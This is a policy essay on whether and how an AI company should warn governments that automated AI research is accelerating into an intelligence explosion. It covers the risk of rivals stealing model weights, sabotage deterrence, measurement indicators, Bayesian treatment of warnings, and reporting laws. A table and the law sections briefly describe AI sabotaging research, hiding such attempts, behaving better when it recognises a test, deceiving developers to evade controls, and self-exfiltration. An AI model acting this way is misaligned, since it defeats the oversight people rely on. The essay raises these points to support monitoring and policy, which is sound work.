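| Model weights | A finished system, limited only by the rival's chips | No |
| A new training method | Possibly months of research, if someone can write the method down | No |
| The best researchers' judgement about what to try | Very useful, but hard for a spy to carry away | No |
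| Which obstacles to faster research have disappeared | A guide to where to spend money and chips | Only if the company gives details |
| The fact that an explosion has begun | A reason to hurry, and some evidence that the approach works | Yes |

Stolen weights would be worse for the leading company than stolen bomb designs were for America. The Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and years of work to turn a design into a weapon. A rival with the weights and enough chips could start running copies of the company's AI researchers almost at once. The company therefore has good reason to guard its weights closely, whether or not it tells anyone about an intelligence explosion.

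Rivals would learn much less from the news alone in 2026 than Moscow did in 1941. Every leading AI company is already trying to automate its research, and Dario Amodei said publicly in September that this was starting to work. Beijing doesn't need a confidential briefing to learn that it is possible, though it might learn from one that the process had gone much further than it thought.

Sharing details is riskier. Officials need the figures that Chan and colleagues want companies to report, such as how far computing power limits research, but a competitor could use them too, just as Soviet engineers used the Smyth Report.

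### How a rival government might respond

A government that learned of an explosion abroad could speed up its own AI research, steal the other country's, try to make a deal or attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now of Meta, argue that a country would sabotage a foreign project rather than let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. It might begin by spying and then secretly disrupt training runs. If that failed, it could attack power stations and finally bomb the data centres.

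Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every government expects others to sabotage a bid for dominance, none should make one. To keep the threat from causing a war, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to know nobody is making a secret bid. On this theory, a rival would want to stop an intelligence explosion.

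Critics doubt that the threat would work. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Sabotage has to succeed before the rival reaches superintelligence, and a company with several data centres and copies of its model's weights might recover quickly. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, pointed out that governments cannot easily see how close a rival is to superintelligence. They might miss the real breakthrough, or bomb a data centre because of a false alarm.

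That second criticism gives reasons both for and against disclosure. If rivals cannot see what is happening, a truthful announcement could prevent an attack based on rumour, but it could also give a hesitant government the proof it was waiting for before attacking. Bas and Coe, cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, studied nuclear programmes and found that a rival's estimate of when a weapon will be ready predicts preventive war better than the fact that someone is building one. A company would therefore be unwise to attach a date to its announcement, such as superintelligence by June, unless its government had already agreed with other countries on what would happen before then.

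An attack is an extreme response, and theft is much easier. In testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, Mahmood warned that methods of stealing AI tend to escalate and could eventually involve substantial support from China's security services. A trailing government that believed it had only months to catch up would have strong reason to provide that support. Good security is therefore most valuable just before an announcement, because a company that announces before securing its weights invites theft.

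The company's own government might also speed up the race. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that in mid-September Trump responded to the industry's calls for a slower pace by announcing a new agency called AI Force. Whatever the agency does, a foreign government would struggle to see its name and timing as a sign of restraint.

### When telling would calm a rival

Disclosure is most likely to calm a rival that fears the leader is further ahead than it is, as America feared the Soviet Union was in the missile race. The leader has to offer evidence, since rivals will expect it to lie. Independent evaluators could help. A statement from METR that research was going twice as fast, with no sign of superintelligence, would be more reassuring than the same statement from Anthropic, at least if Beijing trusted METR.

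If the leader is far ahead, the news could persuade a moderately hostile rival to stop taking risks in a race it cannot win. A very hostile rival might take greater risks, steal or attack. If the two are almost level, the model in *Racing to the precipice* applies most strongly, and telling the rival how close it is could be dangerous. The danger is smaller if both governments already know roughly how close they are, as they probably do when companies publish scores every few weeks.

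The commitments the front-runner offers along with the news may matter more than the size of its lead. In Plan A, both countries accept limits and inspect each other's data centres, so each can learn of the other's progress without having to fear what comes next. A company cannot offer that by itself. It can promise to slow its own research and let evaluators verify that it has, but only a government can promise that the company's competitors will also slow down, or that the army will not use the result.

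Truman's warning to Stalin shows how little a warning achieves without such an offer. At Potsdam in July 1945, eight days after the first atomic test, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and casually mentioned that America had a "new weapon of unusual destructive force". He did not propose the international control that Bohr had wanted, and he did not know that Stalin had already heard about the bomb from Soviet spies. Stalin replied politely that he hoped America would make good use of it against Japan. Stalin then talked of telling his own scientists to hurry, according to the memoirs of Marshal Zhukov, who was with him that evening.

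## How sure must the company be before it speaks?

A company probably won't have proof that an intelligence explosion is beginning in time for a warning to be useful. It has good reason to want proof first, because even a mistaken announcement can alarm rivals. But there is no agreed definition of what it would have to prove. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues call defining an intelligence explosion precisely "tricky" and leave it to future work.

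### Why people inside the company could miss it

Companies usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark is saturated, and no longer useful, once models get nearly everything right. Anthropic describes one in which AI has to reproduce research results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks at least 16 hours long. That was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so a model twice as good might have got much the same result.

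A high score can also overstate a model's ability. In November, Epoch AI tried six leading models on real tasks from its own office, according to *Our latest work*. None of them, including the two that lead its index of AI ability, met the standard it expects of employees.

People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so researchers who use it every day may not be a better source. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, programmers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer AI, programmers who had taken part before finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. The real gain may be much larger, because some programmers dropped out of the comparison rather than do any tasks without AI.

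Even an accurate estimate of speed can exaggerate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project hardly needs. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Redwood Research similarly argued that if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers might still be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

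Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one acceleration to April 2024, when the best scores on Epoch's index began rising nearly twice as fast. Companies began building reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, around the same time, long before AI was doing much of the research.

The estimated size of an acceleration depends on when the analyst assumes it began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the trend that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. The higher figure rests on about two months of data and might reflect a single jump to a larger model. By October there was more data, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR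 put the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

More data may not settle the argument either. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop for experts from AI companies, government and universities. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants could explain away evidence against their own view. Those who expected fast progress blamed the software tools when AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress discounted the growing share of tasks that AI could do, saying these were the easy ones.

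### The proposed indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 things to track. Some show how much of the research AI does, and others whether people can still supervise it.

| Indicator | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | AI is becoming able to do the work | Tests are tidier than real research, and answers can leak into training data |
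| Trials of AI alone against people and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Drills in which researchers tell an AI to sabotage its work | Whether the company would catch it | A drill does not show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
| Tests for deception and similar faults | How much supervision AI needs | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
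| Computing power needed to reach a given score | How fast software is improving | Larger training runs or better data may explain the gain |
| Staff surveys | Where AI saves time | Answers are subjective, and people leave out tasks they no longer do |
| AI's role in major decisions | AI is starting to direct research | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations |
| How researchers spend their time | People are moving from research to supervising AI | Company priorities may have changed |
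| Faults in AI's work | Whether human review is keeping up | Reviewers miss some faults, and companies count them differently |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | A growing need for supervision | A capable AI may hide its attempts |
| Number of researchers and differences in their output | Fewer people can do the same work | People may become more valuable until just before full automation |
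| How the company divides its computing power | More of it runs AI researchers | Customer demand also changes the division |
| Computing's share of research spending | Machines are replacing labour | Chip prices or one big training run can have the same effect |
| What AI may do without approval | How far the company relies on it | Actual practice may be looser than the written rules |

Most of these indicators measure automation that has already happened, and they might barely move at the most important moment. Suppose a research project involves ten kinds of work and takes 100 days, 50 of them spent deciding what to try. If AI does the other nine kinds almost instantly, the project takes 50 days. If AI then learns to decide what to try, the project might take two days. The share of work types that AI can do would have risen only from 90% to 100%, but research would have gone from twice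 its original speed to 50 times.

Toner and colleagues add indicators that might give earlier notice, such as whether AI can complete tasks that take people months, cope with "messy" tasks that have unclear goals, and learn new skills as it works. These abilities are probably necessary for full automation, but only the first had a good measure when the workshop met. They also suggest tracking how fast AI masters increasingly high-level research skills, from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and AI might show little progress on those until shortly before it could do everything.

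Other signs would come from the companies' behaviour. A company that laid off junior engineers while hiring scientists might expect to automate engineering soon, but a fast explosion could sideline people before hiring patterns changed. A longer gap between using a model internally and releasing it might mean that the company valued the model most for research, though in 2026 it could also have meant that the government had asked for a delay. As long as researchers kept finding new kinds of work that only people could do, that would be evidence against an explosion.

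Field and colleagues asked the researchers they interviewed what would change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times. Three people mentioned productivity, and one of them was waiting for AI to make researchers ten times as productive. If a company waited for that before warning leaders, the explosion would probably already be well under way.

### How likely is likely enough?

Suppose the company thinks there is a probability *p* that an explosion has begun. If *B* is the benefit of a timely warning and *C* is the harm from a false alarm, speaking is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, so the company should speak once *p* is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). That threshold is 20% if the benefit is four times the harm, 10% if it is nine times, and 1% if it is 99 times.

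For the public, a timely warning probably does much more good than a false alarm does harm. A false alarm wastes officials' time and may lead to a hurried rule or a nervous reaction abroad, but if the company stays silent during a real explosion, a government could lose most of the months it has to prepare. The company may see a smaller difference, because it suffers much of the embarrassment of a false alarm while other people get most of the benefit of a true one. If it thinks a timely warning does only twice as much good as a false alarm does harm, it will wait until it is 33% sure that an explosion is beginning.

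The company could also investigate before deciding. Suppose it commissions an eleven-week study like METR's, and the study gives the right answer. Waiting avoids any false alarm but loses a fraction *f* of the value of a true warning. With the nine-to-one ratio, waiting is better than warning immediately if 1 − *p* is greater than 9*fp*.

The answer depends on how fast the explosion is. Eleven weeks is about 15% of the seventeen months in the September paper's estimate. If the warning loses value in proportion to the delay, the company should wait for the study unless it is already more than about 43% sure. In the faster of Forethought's plausible cases, eleven weeks would use up nearly all the time, and the company should warn leaders at once if it is more than 11% sure. The company won't know which case it is in, but it could keep evaluators at work permanently so that it never has to wait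 eleven weeks for an answer.

### How much should the leader believe?

A president who hears the warning has to consider how often the company would give one by mistake. Suppose that before the warning he thinks there is a 5% chance that an explosion has begun. In 1,000 such situations, an explosion would have begun in 50 and not in the other 950. A company that warns in 90% of the 50 and 30% of the 950 would give 45 true warnings and 285 false ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that any one warning is true is 45/330, or about 14%. If the company warned in only 5% of the 950, it would give about 48 false warnings, and the chance would be about 49%.

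A company that follows the 10% rule will often be wrong, so the president may well be hearing from the first kind of company. He should still take the warning seriously. A 14% chance of a real explosion justifies any response that would do nine times as much good in a real explosion as harm in a false one, such as sending in auditors. But if a mistaken order to halt research did half as much harm as a correct one did good, the president would need to be 33% sure before giving it, so only the second company's warning would justify the order.

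One false alarm would damage the company's credibility, but not destroy it. Suppose the president thinks the company's false alarm rate is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. He would give its first warning a 21% chance of being true. If that warning proved false, he would think the higher rate more likely, and would put the chance that a second warning was true at about 15%.

A company's silence is informative only if it would usually warn of a real intelligence explosion. If the careful company in the example says nothing, the president's estimate of the chance that one is beginning falls from 5% to about 0.6%. If the company would warn him in only 20% of real cases, because it feared a crackdown, its silence would lower his estimate only to 4.2%.

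These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, because there has never been an intelligence explosion to check a company's warnings against. The president can look at the company's other forecasts instead. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, according to the September paper, AI was writing just over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. He was broadly right about the direction but much too early, which is useful to know about someone who may one day warn the president of an intelligence explosion.

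### Warning people before they can see it

Officials may also reject a correct warning because nothing around them seems to have changed. Amodei wrote in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that people like him had strongly suspected for years that AI would transform every area of policy. Policymakers, he wrote, looked at what AI could do at the time and saw something closer to a new consumer app or a cryptocurrency.

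He conceded that even willing officials would have struggled to write good rules, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Anthropic had the same trouble with its own safety policy. He warned that under a rigid list, requirements that mattered very little could easily take up 95% of the work, while the list left out some of the biggest risks. The company therefore asked governments for measures useful in many possible futures, such as transparency laws, controls on chip exports and better data on jobs.

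By June, Amodei thought Mythos Preview had made the evidence undeniable. He now wanted governments to require independent testing of the most powerful models, as they do for aircraft, and to have the power to block models that failed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers arrive sooner. He still worried that governments were at least a year behind.

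By his account, the early warnings helped produce some modest laws, but most officials changed their minds only after they saw a model do something alarming. A company that warns of an intelligence explosion can't count on a similar demonstration in time.

### Is it hype?

Many people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them sound powerful. Amodei argued that people are worried because the risks are real, and that he has a duty to be open about them. He rejected the view, common in his industry, that AI only needs "better marketing".

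Still, the suspicion is reasonable, because a company that announces it is close to an intelligence explosion is also telling investors that it may soon be far ahead of its competitors. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may release information selectively to attract investment. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that companies might also understate automation for fear of government intervention. Anthropic's public statement in August was calmer than its private one. A president who discounted every alarming figure would sometimes be discounting one that was already too low.

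Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei believes what he says, but notes that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares in the company. Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals would all help Anthropic, since they would make its rivals adopt practices it already follows, and that Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes government policy to suit itself.

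Karpf has a good case against letting Anthropic write the rules, but a weaker one against believing its warning, because a company can profit from a true statement. After his article came out, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which supported the factual part of Amodei's claim. Anthropic has since delayed its next model, which is some evidence that it will act against its commercial interests, although it has also gone ahead with its plans to sell shares.

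Karpf has more serious doubts about outside evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees working beside them, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its accounts before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep.

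METR's conduct so far partly answers this. It received no money for the autumn assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and it published conclusions that were less reassuring than Anthropic's own. But Anthropic could have refused to give METR access, and it could refuse next time.

### Making a warning checkable

The president doesn't need to trust the company's motives if someone else can test its claim. Suppose an outside evaluator would confirm 80% of true warnings and 20% of false ones. Its confirmation would raise the president's belief from 14% to about 39% with the careless company, and from 49% to about 79% with the careful one. These figures assume that the evaluator's errors are independent of the company's. If the evaluator saw only the data that the company chose to show it, its agreement would add much less. It would be more convincing if it had a legal right of access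 and funding from outside the AI companies.

Shared data would also help if companies counted the same things in the same way. A large jump at one company might come from tuning its models to its own tests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and that METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier progress had looked slower than it was or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than others. For staff surveys, METR recommends asking managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, rather than individuals how much faster they feel. It also wants to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they then report.

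The company can make its warning easier to test by attaching a prediction. On the September paper's figures, the second doubling of software after full automation takes about three and a half months. If returns to research were too low for an explosion, say an *r* of 0.7, it would take about six months. If the company published both numbers, outsiders could see within a few months which was closer, as long as they could measure software progress accurately enough.

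The company should also say in advance what would make it speak. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of this kind. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Publishing the threshold narrowed the disagreement, but Anthropic still decides when it has been met.

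A company could use several thresholds instead of one, and tell more people as the evidence grew. One version might look like this:

| Evidence | Who hears | What they could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Several indicators show research speeding up, and evaluators cannot rule out an explosion | Evaluators and a few technical officials | Check the data and ask other companies for theirs |
| Evaluators find that the pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI | The head of government and leaders of the legislature | Send in auditors and start preparations that would be useful anyway |
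| Software doubles again, faster than the last time | The public too | Consider limits on research and activate emergency plans |

On METR's November figures, Anthropic would already be at about the second stage. A false first alert would do little harm, so a company could send it on weak evidence. If a false alert did 0.2 units of harm and a true one did 4 units of good, the company should send it once it was about 5% likely to be true. A company could stall by never declaring the next stage, so the evaluators should be able to declare it without the company's permission.

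## What must companies already report, and to whom?

None of the main American or European laws on advanced AI requires a company to say that an intelligence explosion has begun. California, New York and the European Union make companies report serious accidents quickly and describe the risks of their internal systems on a slower schedule. A company could obey all three sets of rules for months before any official learned how fast its research had become.

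### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and has extra rules for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

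Four kinds of event are reportable. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights. The second is death or injury after the company loses control of a model. The third is actual harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only the fourth can happen before any harm is done. None of the four covers a model that makes research ten times as fast without causing harm or deceiving its developer.

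A large company must also send the office a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An assessment might well discuss automated research, since an AI that improves itself could escape its developer's control. But the company doesn't have to say how much of its research is done by AI or how fast the work is going. Research could also speed up a lot between summaries. On Chan and colleagues' figures, it goes from about four times its starting speed to ten times in roughly three months.

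The office must restrict the internal summary to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot request it. The act allows officials to pass incident reports and some employees' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that clause does not mention the internal summaries. An official alarmed by a summary would need other legal authority to send it to the White House.

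A company must publish a report on a model's risks when it releases the model, but using the model only inside the company does not count as release. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain exploits the same gap in its promise to Britain. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a chief executive who publicly denied a danger he knew about could be breaking the law and would be safer saying nothing.

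The largest fine is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a president who had received a private briefing formed a secret partnership between the federal government and the company, the contract could include secrecy terms, and the company could probably then stop reporting to California without risking a fine.

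### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, so automated research alone would not trigger a report in New York either.

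New York will give companies less time to report an incident. They must do so within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Companies must also send the office summaries about internal deployment at least every three months, unless it agrees to less frequent ones. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the office may share both kinds of document with other government bodies, so a worrying summary could legally reach the federal government. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

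The office may also add reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency, so it could demand figures on automated research without new legislation. However, the law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model that a California company used only for its own research might fall outside the law, unless staff in a New York office also used it.

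### The European Union

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model meets the EU's threshold for the most advanced systems, or if the company learns that it will. The threshold is 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's. But the AI Act's definition of covered models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to the annotated law in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The act's preamble also exempts some purely internal uses. A company that never sold its research model in Europe could therefore argue that the act did not cover the model.

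The EU asks more of companies in a voluntary code of practice, which they can follow to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk. Signatories must always assess loss of control, including the risk that models will create or improve other models autonomously.

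Companies report the results to the Commission's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. The report must describe how the company uses the model to develop other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. For its most capable models on the market, the company must usually update the report every six months, and sooner if something undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable.

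Signatories also divide most major risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. The AI Office receives these estimates without redactions. If a company had a tier for automated research, European officials would have its forecast of when it would reach that tier. These estimates are probably the closest thing to an early warning in any of the rules, though companies may go a year between reviews of the document that contains them.

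The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the largest possible fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on new models in 2026 and will gain it for existing models in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

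| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an urgent report | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A serious incident, such as a death, a major cyberattack or a model copying itself out |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
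| Internal deployment | Risk summaries, usually every three months | Risk summaries, usually every three months | Described in reports on models that are on the market |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Does automated research alone trigger a report? | No | No | Not an urgent one, but signatories of the code must describe it |

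### What the companies have promised

Both state laws require large companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. These companies have promised little so far, but if a company's framework included a promise to tell the government about automated research, the company could be fined for breaking that promise.

Anthropic's current threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the company says it may soon reach. In its 2025 policy, which used different thresholds, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed more than the company's basic protections. Crossing that policy's first threshold for automated research would have led to such a notice, but Anthropic set no deadline for it and did not say what it had to contain.

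The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a "High" threshold at AI that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. The "Critical" threshold was either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. At "Critical", OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out what safeguards it needed. The framework did not commit OpenAI to telling a government.

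A company that relied on the second version of the Critical threshold would speak up very late. By Chan and colleagues' figures, research reaches five times its earlier pace only about two months before it reaches ten times that pace. OpenAI measures the speedup from 2024, and research has already sped up since then, so it would notice somewhat earlier, but most of the time to prepare would still be gone.

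Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and a higher one for AI that can fully do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. If a model crosses a threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the appropriate authorities. So it does not have to tell them if it believes its own precautions have dealt with the risk.

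Any company can also rewrite its framework. California requires only that it publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Whistleblowers

Laws that protect whistleblowers can make staying silent riskier for a company even if they don't require it to report anything. California's act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. If a disclosure contributed to the company's decision to punish an employee, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

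Large companies must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Directors see the reports every quarter, which makes it harder for a chief executive to keep the board uninformed. Executives are not shown reports that accuse them.

The act's protection is narrow and does not cover disclosures to newspapers, such as the one in *AI 2027*. An older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but speeding up research is legal. An ordinary engineer would therefore have to report something else, such as a false public statement or a promise in its framework that the company broke.

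In the earlier example, there was a 22% chance that at least one of 200 insiders would go to the White House. If 20 of them work on risk and the law makes each of those 20 twice as likely to go, the chance rises only to 24%. If the law made all 200 twice as likely to go, the chance would be 39%. A company that valued secrecy so highly that it would tell the president only if the chance of discovery passed 47% would keep quiet in both cases.

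New York's law adds no whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included them, but the final version dropped them along with third-party audits. In Europe, the experts who led drafting of the safety chapter said that existing protections had gaps and asked for a dedicated channel to the AI Office. The Commission opened one in November 2025, but European law would probably do little for an employee fired in San Francisco. If the American government classified the research, a state law could not protect someone who leaked it.

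### The 2024 transparency plan

Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed a broader set of duties in October 2024, though Kokotajlo had supported an earlier California safety bill and Ball had opposed it. Under their proposal, a company would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in its laboratory, judged by the thresholds in its own safety plan. It would also publish the goals and rules it trains its models to follow, as well as its safety cases so that outsiders could criticise them, and it would protect whistleblowers.

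Lawmakers have adopted parts of this proposal. California protects some whistleblowers and makes companies publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The European code requires companies to give the AI Office the rules that a model should follow. But neither requires a company to tell the public when a capability first appears in the laboratory, the part of the proposal that would matter most in an intelligence explosion. Under the proposal, if automated research were one of the thresholds in a company's safety plan, the company would have to announce reaching it even if it never released the model.

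Under a duty like this, a company would have less reason to expect a crackdown for reporting, because a regular report would not be an admission of wrongdoing. It would also lose less by being honest, since its rivals would have to report too. It would not have to decide how sure to be before speaking, because it would send the same figures every quarter whether or not they were alarming. Officials could compare figures from several companies and notice an acceleration that no single company was willing to announce.

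### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory testing in June, went further at the end of November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block an internal training run as well as a public release.
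3. Independent evaluators would work inside every leading company with roughly the access that employees have.
4. A company would wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. A qualified agency would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until their safety and security had improved to match.

The first principle would close the gap around internal deployment, because a company would have duties before it released anything. The fourth would probably reveal even more, because an agency enforcing a waiting period has to know when the company finished training a model, how capable the model is and what the company is using it for. A president would want to know much the same facts at the start of an intelligence explosion.

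Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he thinks even the best practices Anthropic wants others to copy are badly inadequate.

Most of the other criticism is that the speed limit is too weak. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that AI would escape human control after six more generations and calculated that six such pauses would delay this by 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, whatever its rivals do.

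Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, was more favorable in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supporting the requirements for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With 14-day waits throughout, he estimated delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for research, and he wants America to pause that research as soon as possible while it negotiates with China.

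Two months is not much, but it would help a president who had fewer than seven left and had already begun to prepare.

Legislation would partly answer Karpf's objection to Anthropic writing the rules, because an agency would make the final decisions. That agency would be powerful; the investor Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, thinks the testing and pacing principles together come close to a licence to train. He adds that OpenAI's leaders, who published their own call for limits on the same day, named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

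### What Congress is considering

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their systems. A company that broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day, so a week of violations would bring a larger fine than New York's maximum for a second violation. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, including those who go to Congress. It would cover far more employees than California's act does.

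Any bill this Congress has not passed lapses in early January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats, whose party will then control both chambers, are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but it would still need the president's signature. The three bills Amodei supports by name would restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, but would not require American companies to report anything about their research.

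### Can a company get around the rules?

California and New York define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and an intelligence explosion would make that definition less useful. If software became 32 times as efficient, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would need only about 3 × 10^25. That is well below both states' thresholds, but the model would be just as dangerous. The leading companies would probably spend some of the gain on bigger models that stayed above the thresholds. But they could run much of their research on smaller models, and a smaller competitor might never reach the thresholds. Europe's threshold is lower, and the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that it might soon cover hundreds of models, too many for the AI Office to watch.

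If a waiting period applies only above a capability threshold, such as "significantly greater capabilities", a company could avoid it by making many small improvements and calling none of them significant. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every improvement, which he describes as generous. Evaluators inside the company could catch this tactic more easily than officials who see only the paperwork, so the waiting period depends heavily on Amodei's third principle.

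Quarterly figures are harder to manipulate than a single threshold, because a company would have to keep distorting them consistently. It could still choose flattering definitions. For instance, if regulators asked what share of research tasks AI does, a company could lower the figure by counting each meeting as a task. Officials would need to set the definitions themselves and let someone independent check the raw data.

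### Would the reports reach anyone who could act?

The two state laws send companies' reports to a state emergency office or a bank regulator, which are strange places to report an intelligence explosion. Neither law lets the office that receives the reports order a company to stop its research. The office can only pass on what it is allowed to share, and officials in Washington may not read it. The European Commission can restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, but that would not stop a company from using the model for research in California.

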